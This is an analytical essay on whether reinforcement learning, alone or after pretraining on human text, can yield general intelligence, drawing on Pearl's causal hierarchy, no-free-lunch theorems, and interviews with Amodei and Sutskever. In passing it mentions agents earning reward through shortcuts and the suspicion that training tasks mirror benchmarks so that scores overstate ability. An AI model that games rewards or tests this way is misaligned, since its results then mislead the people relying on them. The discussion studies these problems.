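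Their evidence comes from three experiments. In one, they gave six language models the rules of two deliberately obscure programming languages, along with worked examples, and asked them to write simple programs. Average accuracy was 12% in one language and 29% in the other, although the same tasks are easy in ordinary languages. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL after pretraining, did best overall, but even with ten examples it sorted five elements only 1% of the time.

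In another experiment, they trained programs to play Go on a small 9×9 board. A program trained by RL from scratch won every game against one that had only imitated strong human players. It won 66% of games against a program trained by imitation and then by RL with a mild penalty for departing from the style it had imitated, and 92% when the penalty was stricter.

The last experiment used a small pretrained language model and multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. RL alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the researchers first trained it on questions with answers but no intermediate steps and then applied RL, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on new ones. It had learned to answer immediately, so it did not produce the steps that RL could have improved.

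These results support the claim that imitation can restrict later exploration, but they don't show that general intelligence requires RL from the start. Every model in the vector experiment had already learned from a large amount of text. The experiment counts against training on bare answers just before RL. In Go, the authors expect both methods to reach the same policy without the penalty, given enough training. The language models in the programming tests date from 2024, and comparing them does not isolate the effect of RL.

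Han and colleagues propose starting with RL on artificial games and puzzles that use few symbols, then moving gradually to language, because fewer symbols make the search smaller. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10^46 possible ten-token answers, so a model that began by writing at random would almost never earn a reward. With ten symbols, there are 10 billion. They would also keep factual knowledge in a separate memory and let the reasoning system see only a little text at a time, so that it has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. They concede that the training would be expensive and that skills learned on artificial tasks might not transfer to language. Sutton's remark about small worlds also applies here.

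### Can RL learn to design RL agents?

Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, tests the hypothesis that reward is enough for general intelligence on an ability that Silver and colleagues did not discuss. People can design RL agents, so a generally intelligent system should be able to as well. If the hypothesis is true, there should be an environment in which an RL agent can learn to design other RL agents.

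Alexander argues that defenders who proceed one ability at a time will never finish. Once they have shown that an RL agent can learn chess, they have to show that one can learn to design agents that learn chess, then that one can learn to design the designers, and so on. He sketches an environment that might end this regress. In it, a parent agent writes a child agent in a fixed number of keystrokes and receives a reward equal to the child's measured performance. Without the fixed number, the parent might do better by producing simple agents quickly. If an agent worth 1 point took 10 keystrokes to write and one worth 2 points took 100, the simple agents would bring five times as much reward per keystroke.

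The difficulty is measuring how good an agent is in general. No program can compute the best-known measure, which combines an agent's performance across a vast range of environments, although researchers have proposed approximations. Alexander takes no position on whether RL can master the task, but he doubts that running today's agents in such an environment would have dramatic results.

A defender could use a more modest measure, such as the child's score on a fixed set of tasks, which is how human researchers often compare their designs. Each new child would then be an untried program that the parent could try. The parent might learn to write agents that do well on the chosen tasks and badly elsewhere, but human designers have this problem too. No one has shown that people can design agents that design agents without end, either. Alexander's objection therefore doesn't refute the conjecture,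 but it does show that no list of abilities, however long, will establish it.

His more damaging point is that an environment may seem to demand an ability when the agent can earn the reward by a shortcut, as when image classifiers learned to associate rulers with malignant tumours. Similarly, a robot that always walks round the table gets its reward without learning what string does. This is a problem for Silver and colleagues because their argument depends on agents acquiring the abilities that their environments appear to require.

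Some defenders might answer that evolution was a form of RL and has already produced human intelligence. Alexander doubts that evolution was RL, because it gives organisms no reward during their lives, and there is no obvious number to treat as one. Fertility would not clearly work, for example, because a mutation might increase it for many generations until a heat wave killed all the descendants who carried the mutation.

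### Is the hypothesis circular?

A common complaint is that "reward is enough" only restates that abilities are useful. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat compared the claim to Molière's joke about a scholar who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as maximizing reward.

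They had anticipated part of this complaint. Saying that an animal can tell crocodiles from logs describes what it does, whereas the danger of being eaten explains why it has the ability. That is a real explanation, but it doesn't tell us how the animal acquired the ability, or whether another learner would. The complaint is fair against the claim that an agent that gets the maximum reward must have whatever abilities that requires. It doesn't apply to the conjecture about learning, which we can test by giving an agent a simple reward and seeing which abilities appear.

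Roitblat disputes what AlphaZero contributes to such a test. Its designers gave it the rules, a representation of the board and a method for searching possible moves. It did not have to discover that players take turns, and it could not take actions outside the game, such as throwing the stones on the floor. He concludes that most of its intelligence came from the people who reduced Go to a problem of this form, and that a general intelligence would have to do that itself. AlphaZero does show that reward can produce abilities nobody programmed, but it started with a lot of structure that an agent in an unfamiliar world would lack.

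Other critics question whether a single number can represent every goal. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue against this in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a standard reward function can capture someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. One is that the person can rank any two outcomes, which may be unreasonable when the choice is between happiness and justice. These objections restrict the goals we can give an agent, but they don't settle whether the agent can find out what its actions do.

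Roitblat's remaining argument, which applies directly to untried actions, is that reward selects among alternatives but does not create them. A mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. The objection is easy to answer for the robot and the string, because the motors that pull can also push. More generally, a small set of basic actions can be combined into an enormous number of new ones. Every computer program is a sequence of keystrokes, so an agent with a keyboard has the actions it needs to write programs that nobody has thought of.

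In the same example, the agent also needs some expectation about which untried actions are worth trying, and it needs this before the rewards arrive. With 100 keys there are 10^40 sequences of only 20 keystrokes, and nearly all of them are useless. An agent that tried them at random would make little progress, whatever the reward.

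## The case for scale: pretraining on human records, then reinforcement learning

The large AI companies pretrain a language model on human writing to give it expectations about which untried actions are worth trying. They then apply RL to it on a growing range of tasks. Supporters think the model can learn from the writing what people discovered by acting, and that RL can teach it to use this knowledge, even in situations that neither stage of training contained.

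### Amodei's argument from breadth

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made the case for scale in a February 2026 conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei*. He still holds what he called in 2017 "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients. These include computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that a system can keep getting better at, such as predicting text or earning reward.

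Amodei sees no deep difference between pretraining and RL. In mathematics contests, he said, a model's performance is log-linear in the length of its RL training, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. For example, if going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps raised a score from 40% to 55%, going on to 100,000 steps would raise it to about 70%. He said Anthropic sees the same scaling across many kinds of RL tasks. But developers train models for these tasks, so we can't infer from the pattern how a model will do on unfamiliar ones.

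For those, Amodei relies on the history of pretraining. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on a narrow set of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it, and did not generalize well to other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model at that stage would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to numbers it had never seen. Amodei expects RL to generalize more broadly too, as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. They build these tasks, he said, "not because we want to cover a specific document or a specific skill", but to get the model to generalize.

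Patel asked why companies would bother to teach a model particular office programs if it could soon learn them on the job. Amodei admitted it was puzzling that pretraining uses trillions of tokens, more words than any person sees. He tentatively suggested that training a network from random weights does some of what evolution did for the human brain. After training, a model can learn quickly from its context. The robot that pushes the block once, sees that it has not moved and walks round it for the rest of the session would be learning this way.

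The comparison with GPT-2 is imperfect because the internet already existed, whereas someone has to build each RL task and decide how to score it. Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to score, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. A first mission to Mars would consist largely of untried actions. Amodei said models already generalize substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he offered no measurements when Patel pressed him.

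### Text as a record of interventions

People have written sentences like "I pushed the rope and it just bunched up," which report an intervention and its result. A model trained on these sentences did not perform the interventions, but people did, so the text contains more than the passive observations Pearl had in mind when he said that seeing cannot answer questions about doing.

This could help the robot that has only ever pulled. Suppose its camera shows that the object in its grip is made of twisted fibres. From its own record, the robot has no reason to think the fibres matter, because rods and taut strings respond to a pull in the same way. But if its controller is a language model, it may have learned from text that twisted fibres usually mean string or rope, and that neither can push a block. The robot could then predict from the fibres that a push would probably fail.

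Written reports are weaker evidence than a trial. If reports of this kind are right 95% of the time, one report that string can't push an object multiplies the odds that this is true by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Two independent reports multiply the odds by 361, but if the second writer copied the first, the two together multiply them by only 19. Copying is common on the internet, and a model that counts copies as separate reports will be too confident.

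Explanations are more useful than reports because they apply to cases nobody has reported. Once we know that a string curls up when pushed because it has no stiffness, we can predict what will happen if we push a block with a necklace or cooked spaghetti. A language model that had learned this explanation, and could apply it, could make useful predictions about actions that neither it nor any writer had tried. This is the best reply supporters of scale have to the premise that RL gives a learner no reliable assumptions about such actions. Pretraining supplies the assumptions, which ultimately come from people.

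RL is still useful after pretraining because a pretrained model may have relevant knowledge and fail to use it. For example, a model that continues a plan in the style of a careless writer may produce a careless plan. RL strengthens behavior from successful attempts, which in long tasks may include habits such as testing an object before relying on it.

Pretraining also makes it more likely that some attempts will succeed in the first place. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

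1 − (1 − p)⁸.

If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 57% when p is 10% and about 8% when p is 1%. When p is one in a million, the chance is less than one in 100,000, and the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. So a model that starts with human knowledge can learn from RL on tasks where a model that starts from scratch would almost never get a reward.

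### Pearl's concession and the firing squad

Pearl accepted part of this reasoning in 2023. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made him reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions. He had not considered that the data might be text, which can contain information about interventions and what would have happened otherwise. He said the restrictions of the causal hierarchy "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had found no mistake in the proof, but it assumes data from the level of seeing, and human writing includes information from all three levels.

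He had tried ChatGPT on an example from *The Book of Why*, his book with Mackenzie. A captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire, and the prisoner dies. The hindsight counterfactual is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. If the soldiers always obey and one shot is enough to kill, we can infer that the second soldier also fired, so the prisoner would have died anyway.

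ChatGPT's first answer digressed into the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner could still have died if the second soldier had acted on the signal. After Pearl prompted it further, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead, and correctly called this overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Pearl gave the last answer an A+.

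The test is weaker evidence than the grade suggests. The final answer began by restating the rules that made it correct, the example comes from a well-known book, and Pearl had to coax the answer out. The philosopher Justin Tiehen makes a more general objection to Pearl's proposed "mini-Turing test", in which a machine hears a simple story and answers causal questions about it about as well as a three-year-old. His paper *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* argues that we should expect language models to pass eventually, but that they could do so without grasping interventions or counterfactuals, so the test is flawed.

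Pearl did not think ChatGPT had a causal model. He said that if you asked it about inoculations in a story with the same structure, you would have to prompt it again from scratch. He did not report testing this, but a test would be easy to run. We could tell the model that a patient received two vaccines, either of which protects completely, and ask whether she would have been safe without the first. If a model correctly answered many such questions, with new subjects and new arrangements of causes, it would be hard to dismiss its answers as copied from a book.

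Pearl himself gave a reason for this in a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*. The number of causal questions grows so fast with the number of variables that a program faking its answers from memory could not store them all. If we can turn each of 20 switches on or off or leave it alone, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations to ask about. Pearl added that language models get round this problem by taking answers from people on the internet. They can do that only where people have already given an answer, so correct answers to new questions would be evidence that the models are not just repeating what people wrote.

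### Questions that nobody has answered

Pearl also described to The Peterman Post a test in which a model could not simply summarize what people have already worked out. He would take away the articles in which doctors interpret the evidence, give the model raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, let it run experiments, and see whether it could act as an automated scientist. He thinks current language models would fail.

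No human scientist could easily pass this test either, since scientists also learn most of what they know from other people. The baby in Pearl's crib learns without the internet but does not discover the causes of cancer. A fairer test would let the model keep its general knowledge and ask it about something nobody has explained.

A comment under *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* gives an example. A program trained on numerical health records might predict the effects of smoking well enough on Earth, where the records include smokers, but it would do worse on the International Space Station, where no one smokes. A language model has more information to use, including what people have written about lungs, ventilation and weightlessness. But it would have to combine this information correctly, and knowing the parts separately may not be enough, as with the two switches and the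 lamp.

In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Krishnan (2025) doubts that training on patterns will lead a model to the right explanation. Many different rules can produce the same pattern, so a model that predicts the pattern well may have learned the wrong rule. He compares language models to ancient astronomers, who fitted the paths of the planets by adding circles to circles and never arrived at the law of gravity. Such a scheme can predict where Mars will be next year, but it does not help work out how to send a spacecraft there.

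Krishnan also thinks that training can reduce the problem. A model that reasons in steps can notice that a pattern is wrong and look for another. He writes that when models train in live environments, with internet access and meaningful rewards, they learn patterns closer to the ones developers want. When the interviewer from The Peterman Post suggested sending out robots to experiment and feeding their results to a language model, Pearl agreed that this could supply some of what is missing. But he also wants to add explicit causal reasoning, which the laboratories hope enough training will produce.

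### Asking a model about string

Asking a language model whether you can push something with a string would tell us little now, because Minsky's interview about it is online and a model could repeat his answer. A better question changes the situation so that the familiar answer is wrong. For example, a string can push if it is frozen stiff, or if it fits snugly inside a narrow tube and has no room to curl up. A model that answered correctly in both cases, and gave the right reasons, would probably be using an explanation.

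*Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (2023) applies this kind of alteration to the sizes of objects. Its questions come with a context that reverses the usual relationship, much like asking whether a cat is bigger than a house after explaining that the house is a toy. Even large models did poorly, because they tended to give the answer that would normally be right. People can imagine the situation and answer accordingly.

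That result is three years old, and models have changed quickly. *PIQA* (2019), which tested models on questions about everyday physical tasks, found that the best pretrained models lacked some of the most basic knowledge of physical properties, and presented this as evidence that learning about the world from language alone is limiting. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) looked for the causal structure that one theory attributes to people's concepts, and found evidence of it in GPT-4 but not in GPT-3. So a gap in one model may not be a permanent limit of the method.

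A more recent survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), still reports systematic failures on physical questions that require more than knowing what words mean, and attributes them largely to the limits of text. The models it lists as struggling with formal physics include o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and early 2025, so the survey is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

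Even a perfect score on altered string questions would not show whether a model would think about the string unprompted, because the questions draw its attention to it. In a real task, a model planning how to return a block to the far side of a table would have to notice for itself that the object in the robot's grip might bend. Supporters of scale expect RL on long tasks to teach this.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

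Accurate records of what people did can mislead a model that later acts for itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrated this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records omit what the expert knew. The expert opens box 1 in half of the records and box 2 in the other half, and finds a prize every time.

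The model cannot predict which box the expert will open, but once the expert opens box 1, it can assign probability 1 to the prize being inside. When the model has to choose, it picks each box half the time, as the expert did. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The location of the prize is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and the result.

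Their opening example is an imaginary fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, and it agrees that the menu is tacos, but when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers. The assistant only guessed the menu, but it treats its guess as if someone who knew had written it.

The remedy is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the box the model opens, then

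P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The mistaken calculation uses P(θ | a), which is 1 for the chosen box, where it should use P(θ), the probability before the model chose. Choosing a box therefore provides no evidence about where the prize is, but opening it does. If the model finds a frog, the prize must be in the other box.

A trial does not always correct the delusion. Suppose our robot imitates people who could tell rods from strings by touch, and who pushed 99% of the time with a rod but only 1% of the time with a string. The robot can't feel the difference. Each time it pushes, it wrongly counts the push as evidence and multiplies the odds in favour of a rod by 99. If its measurements are poor, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the block's failure to move will typically favour a string by only e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1. The robot's odds in favour of a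 rod therefore rise with each push, even though the block stays where it is. If it treated its pushes as interventions, 20 of them would typically give odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of a string.

This remedy requires causal knowledge. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the model would be right to treat its choice as evidence, but the records of choices and prizes would look the same. The problem also disappears if the model can see what the expert saw, for example through transparent boxes. Ordinary RL agents avoid it because their designers treat actions as choices rather than data to explain. Ortega and colleagues also found that a model can learn this distinction from ordinary supervised training if it includes corrections based on what the right action would have been.

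Since 2021, developers have made RL a standard stage in training language models, so the models also learn from the results of their own actions. A model that was falsely certain about the boxes would lose reward whenever that certainty led it to make a mistake. RL should therefore discourage the error in tasks like those it covers. In other tasks, the model may still rely on what it learned from other people's records.

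### Sutskever's doubt

Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, when companies could count on more data and computing power to produce a better model. He said the supply of pretraining data is finite, and that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the field had to return to research.

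Sutskever's main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most of us would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers choose RL tasks that resemble the published tests, which would make test scores overstate how useful the models are. A model that scores well may fix one bug by introducing another, then bring back the first when the user complains.

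One could reply, as Amodei does, that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively little practice, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, not just better starting assumptions. He has ideas about what it is but declined to discuss them.

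Sutskever later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Better models since then are therefore consistent with his view, which will be hard to test until he says what is missing. He and Amodei both have a financial interest in whether current methods are enough, since Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach and Amodei's sells models trained with current methods.

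Amodei and Sutskever agree that people learn from far less data than models do. They disagree about whether training on more kinds of task will make up for this. Developers could test this by leaving an entire kind of task out of training, rather than a few problems of a familiar kind, and comparing how much practice a model and a person need to learn it. The model's first attempt would be especially informative, because some untried actions can be attempted only once.

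## What the theorems rule out, and what they leave open

The critics' argument starts from the premise that the results of the actions a learner has tried do not always determine what untried actions would do. Several theorems bear on this premise. They are easy to overstate because each compares two particular kinds of information, and the best-known one does not concern untried actions.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

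*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that for almost every causal model, complete information at one level of Pearl's hierarchy does not determine the answers to questions at the next level up. The paper calls this the causal hierarchy theorem. Complete information means unlimited data, so more data of the same kind would not help, and neither would more memory or computing time.

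As the theorem defines it, a causal model M also includes a probability distribution over its hidden variables, so it has an answer to every question at all three levels. Let L₁(M) be everything an observer could learn about M by watching, L₂(M) the results of every possible experiment on M, and L₃(M) the answers to every question about what would have happened otherwise. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem using a definition of collapse. For i < j, level j collapses to level i in a model M* if, for every model M,

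Lᵢ(M) = Lᵢ(M*) implies Lⱼ(M) = Lⱼ(M*).

When two levels collapse, any model that matches M* at the lower level also matches it at the higher one, so lower-level data would be enough to answer the higher-level questions. The theorem is that the set of models in which this happens has measure zero. These models are like the points on a line of no width drawn on a dartboard. There are infinitely many of them, but a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting one.

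Such models may still exist, and we may encounter one, since nobody picked our world at random from the set of all causal models. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), by Ibeling and Icard, who also worked on the original theorem, shows that the gap between seeing and doing has no exceptions, because observation alone never determines the results of all experiments, but that the gap between doing and imagining has some. In a fully deterministic model, for example, a hindsight question has the same answer as an experiment. If a chess program always replies to the same position with the same move, we can find out what it would have done after a different move by setting up the position again and playing that move.

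A learner can't avoid the theorem's limits by thinking in broader concepts, such as "string" instead of the fibres that make it up. *Neural Causal Abstractions* proves a version of the theorem for models that group detailed variables into coarser ones.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, in a family of simple models, specifying the results of all experiments on n yes-or-no variables can require a number of bits proportional to n² beyond what unlimited observational data provides. Doubling the number of variables would then roughly quadruple the number of missing bits. The result is also mildly encouraging for these models. The number of possible experiments grows as 3ⁿ, as in the earlier example of the 20 switches, so if about n² bits are enough to specify all of their results, most of those results must repeat information that others contain.

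The hierarchy theorem is a poor fit for the critics' premise, though, because it compares only whole levels. The gap between seeing and doing concerns a learner that has performed no experiments. The gap between doing and imagining remains even for a learner that has performed every possible experiment, since L₂(M) contains all their results. A robot that has pulled an object many times but never pushed it has part of L₂(M), so neither case describes it.

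### The coin that no experiment reveals

A small example is enough to prove that there is a gap between doing and imagining. Let X be 1 if a patient takes a drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. A hidden fair coin, U, determines which of two types the patient is. Compare two models:

Model A: Y = U

Model B: Y = X xor U

"X xor U" is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In model A, the drug does nothing, while in model B it cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering.

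| Patient's type | Model A, no drug | Model A, drug | Model B, no drug | Model B, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Stays ill | Stays ill | Stays ill | Recovers |
| U = 1 | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Stays ill |

In both models, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) are 0.5, so a trial with a billion patients would find the same recovery rates whichever model is true. But the models differ on what would have happened to a patient who did not take the drug (X = 0) and did not recover (Y = 0) if that patient had taken it. In both models this patient's U must be 0, so with the drug the patient would not have recovered in model A and would have recovered in model B.

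We can get any probability in between by mixing the two models, so we can learn nothing about the hindsight question from these experiments. Other experiments narrow the answer only to a range. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%. Out of 100 patients, 50 would stay ill without it. The drug adds 20 recoveries, so it must cure at least 20 of those 50, or 40%. It could also cure all 50, if it harmed 30 of the 50 who would have recovered without it. The chance that an untreated patient who stayed ill would have recovered with the drug is therefore between 40% and 100%. If we assume that the drug never harms anyone, the chance is exactly 40%, but we cannot confirm that assumption from the trial.

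### Two drugs that nobody has combined

Untried actions leave a different gap, which lies within the level of doing. Suppose that 50% of patients recover without treatment, 70% recover on drug A alone, and 70% recover on drug B alone. Nobody has ever taken both. Let a be 1 for patients who take drug A and 0 for the rest, and let b be the same for drug B. We can write the recovery rate as

P(recovery | do(a, b)) = 0.5 + 0.2a + 0.2b + c·ab,

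where c measures how the drugs interact. If c is 0, the benefits simply add up and 90% of patients recover on both drugs. If c is −0.7, perhaps because the drugs react to form a poison, only 20% do. In every trial so far, a or b was 0, so the term containing c vanished. Larger trials of the same kind would measure the 50% and the two 70% figures more precisely and would still give no information about c.

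This is the same problem as with the two switches and the lamp, and it does support the critics' premise. It also arises in practice. In their 2026 introduction to causal RL, Bareinboim and colleagues describe a physician who needs to know the joint effects of several drugs as well as their individual effects, but must not experiment unethically on patients to find out.

Assuming that interactions are limited can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Twenty drugs can be combined in more than a million ways. If the drugs don't interact at all, we can predict the effect of every combination from 21 groups of patients, one untreated and one for each drug. If they interact only in pairs, we need another 190 groups, one for each pair. From those 211 groups we could predict the effects of all the other combinations, nearly all of which no patient has ever taken. The 211 groups alone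 could not show that the assumption was true, because none of them takes more than two drugs, but a single three-drug result that differed from the prediction would show that it was false.

### What an agent learns from its own actions

An online RL agent has information at the level of doing, and Schulte and Poupart prove how far this takes it. Let o be what the agent has observed before it acts, a an action, and Y the result. Under their assumptions,

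P(Y | o, do(a)) = P(Y | o, a).

The right side is how often that result occurred in the agent's own records of taking *a* in such situations. Ordinary RL estimates this frequency, so it learns causal effects without needing a causal model.

They prove a similar result for what-if questions. If the agent actually took a different action, a′, then

P(Y | o, a′, do(a)) = P(Y | o, a).

The equation doesn't extend to hindsight questions, because the outcome can reveal something hidden, such as the unfit goalkeeper in the earlier example.

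These results assume, among other things, that causes come before their effects and that the data preserve this order. Schulte and Poupart mention a car whose records show the driver braking and the car's own brake light coming on at the same time. A learner could mistake the light for a reason to brake rather than a result of braking.

The learner must also observe everything that influenced the choice of action, apart from random noise that affects nothing else. An online agent meets this condition because it chooses its actions based on its own observations. An ε-greedy agent's random picks are allowed too, since they are connected to the reward only through the action. An offline learner may not meet the condition. For example, if it learns to drive from drone footage that doesn't show tail lights, it can't observe what made the recorded drivers brake.

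A model of a clinic in the 2026 introduction shows how badly this can mislead a learner. Physicians give treatment 1 to the youngest 80% of patients and treatment 0 to the oldest 20%. With one choice of numbers, the youngest 40% of patients would recover on treatment 0, but only the youngest 20% would recover on treatment 1. The physicians never give treatment 0 to anyone young enough to benefit, so their records show no recoveries among patients given treatment 0 and a 25% recovery rate among those given treatment 1. An offline learner that could not see the patients' ages would choose treatment 1. An agent that assigned the treatments at random would find recovery rates of 40% for treatment 0 and 20% for treatment 1.

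Schulte and Poupart also assume that the environment's rules stay the same over time, which is the assumption that Hume said we cannot justify.

Finally, the agent must have explored the action. P(Y | o, a) is the probability of Y and a together, given o, divided by the probability of a given o. If the agent never takes action a in situation o, the denominator is zero and P(Y | o, a) is undefined. The same problem arises when an agent reuses another agent's experiments. The standard method, given in *Towards Causal Reinforcement Learning (CRL)* (Bareinboim, 2020), weights each recorded result by how often the new policy would take the action divided by how often the old one did. If the old policy pushed 1% of the time and the new one would push half the time, each recorded push counts 50 times. If the old policy never pushed, there are no recorded pushes to weight.

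Schulte and Poupart's theorem supports the defenders of RL for every action the agent tries often enough. For other actions, it gives no reason to expect the agent's predictions to be either good or bad.

### Deriving an untried action from tried ones

Before his remark to Mackenzie about the third chess move, Pearl had treated the subject more carefully in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019). He considered whether RL is as powerful as a causal model for predicting the effects of interventions, and his answer was a qualified yes. An RL agent can learn the consequences of the interventions it makes in training, he wrote, "but ONLY those interventions", and it needs a causal model to predict any others. He then showed how a causal model can help.

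Suppose an agent can set a variable Z, which influences X, which in turn influences Y. It has never set X directly. For a suitable causal model,

P(y | do(x)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z)).

Everything on the right comes from experiments on Z, so the agent can calculate the effect of an action it has never taken.

We can apply this to Pearl's example of diet and cholesterol, using made-up numbers. Researchers put 1,000 people on a diet. Cholesterol falls to a low level in 600 of them, and 480 of these have healthy hearts ten years later. Of the 400 whose cholesterol stays high, 200 have healthy hearts. A company then develops a drug that would give everyone low cholesterol and have no other effect. If the diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, and nothing hidden affects both cholesterol and the heart, the formula gives 0.48 / 0.60, so the researchers can predict that 80% of people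 on the drug would have healthy hearts, although nobody has taken it.

But perhaps cholesterol has no effect on the heart, and the 600 people whose cholesterol fell were the ones who exercised. Exercise would then have made the diet work better and also protected their hearts. The drug would not make anyone exercise, so the proportion with healthy hearts would stay at 68%, as in the trial as a whole. The diet trial would give the same results under either explanation. Pearl also describes a model in which no algorithm can calculate the effect of X from experiments on Z. He concludes that an RL agent without a causal model could not even tell whether its results were enough to choose among the untried actions.

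Other experiments can sometimes test the assumptions. Suppose the researchers try a stricter diet that lowers cholesterol in 90% of people. If cholesterol is what matters, the proportion with healthy hearts should be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77%. If exercise is what matters, it should still be 68%. A trial of the stricter diet would therefore provide evidence about the drug. Pearl compares such indirect tests to the discovery of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had seen it. The test isn't conclusive, since the stricter diet might help the heart in some other way.

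But Pearl's formula has the same weakness as Schulte and Poupart's. It divides by P(x | do(z)), the probability that the tried action brings about the state that the untried action would produce. The diet sometimes produces low cholesterol, so the researchers have seen the effects of low cholesterol. A robot that has only pulled has never put the object it holds under compression, so this probability is zero and the robot cannot use the formula to predict what a push would do.

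The robot would need to know the mechanism to predict the effect of the push. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues acknowledge that when scientists have worked out the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics and parts of molecular biology, they can calculate the answer to any causal question directly. The two-drug example doesn't require a full mechanism, only a reason to think that c is close to zero.

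### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

The drug example shows that past results may not entail the effect of an untried action, but we might still be able to predict that effect better than by guessing. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to rule this out. They show that if every possible world is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well, on average, at predicting cases outside their data.

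A small case shows this. If there are three untried actions, and each either works or fails, there are eight possible combinations of results, all consistent with what the learner has seen so far. Any set of three predictions is right about a given action in four of the eight combinations, so on average across the eight it gets 1.5 out of 3 right, the same as guessing. This average is the same for a learner that has studied a million trials of other actions, one that has studied none, and one that always predicts the opposite of what its experience suggests.

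The weak point is the condition that all worlds are equally likely. In most of those worlds, the result of one action has no connection with the result of a similar one. If our world were like that, a robot that had pulled a block 4 cm and 6 cm could not predict what a 5 cm pull would do, and no program could learn to recognize a new photograph of a cat. Programs can do this, so our world evidently has patterns that some methods exploit better than others. Suppose an untried action gives the same result as the most similar tried action 80% of the time. A learner that expects the same result will be right 80% of the time, and one that expects the opposite will be right 20% of the time.

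The theorems show that no method predicts well in every possible world. A learner that predicts well beyond its data has assumptions that suit the world it is in. Similarly, Ibeling and Icard show that causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of causal models. "Meager" is a mathematical sense of "negligible" that, unlike measure zero, does not depend on assigning sizes to sets of models. Neither result is specific to RL or establishes whether a particular system has suitable assumptions.

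### Whether the hindsight gap costs reward

RL cannot in general answer hindsight questions from its records. But would an agent that could answer them earn more reward?

In the coin example it would not. Every policy cures half of the patients in both model A and model B, so a doctor who knew which model was true could do no better than one who didn't. More generally, an agent has to choose its action before it knows the result. Following a policy is an intervention, and the policy's average reward is a result of that intervention. So if two environments give the same results in every experiment, every policy earns the same average reward in both.

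Hindsight could still be useful in other ways. In model B, a test that revealed each patient's type would allow doctors to cure everyone, while in model A it would be worthless. Knowing that an untreated patient would have recovered with the drug would give a doctor a reason to look for such a test. Hindsight can also speed up learning. Schulte and Poupart cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, who used a causal model to work out what would have happened in past situations if the agent had acted differently. When they added these imagined cases to the training data, the agent learned a good policy faster. Some tasks also require hindsight directly, such as finding out whether a surgeon's decision caused a patient's death. An agent whose reward depends on the correct answer would need a causal model or some substitute for one.

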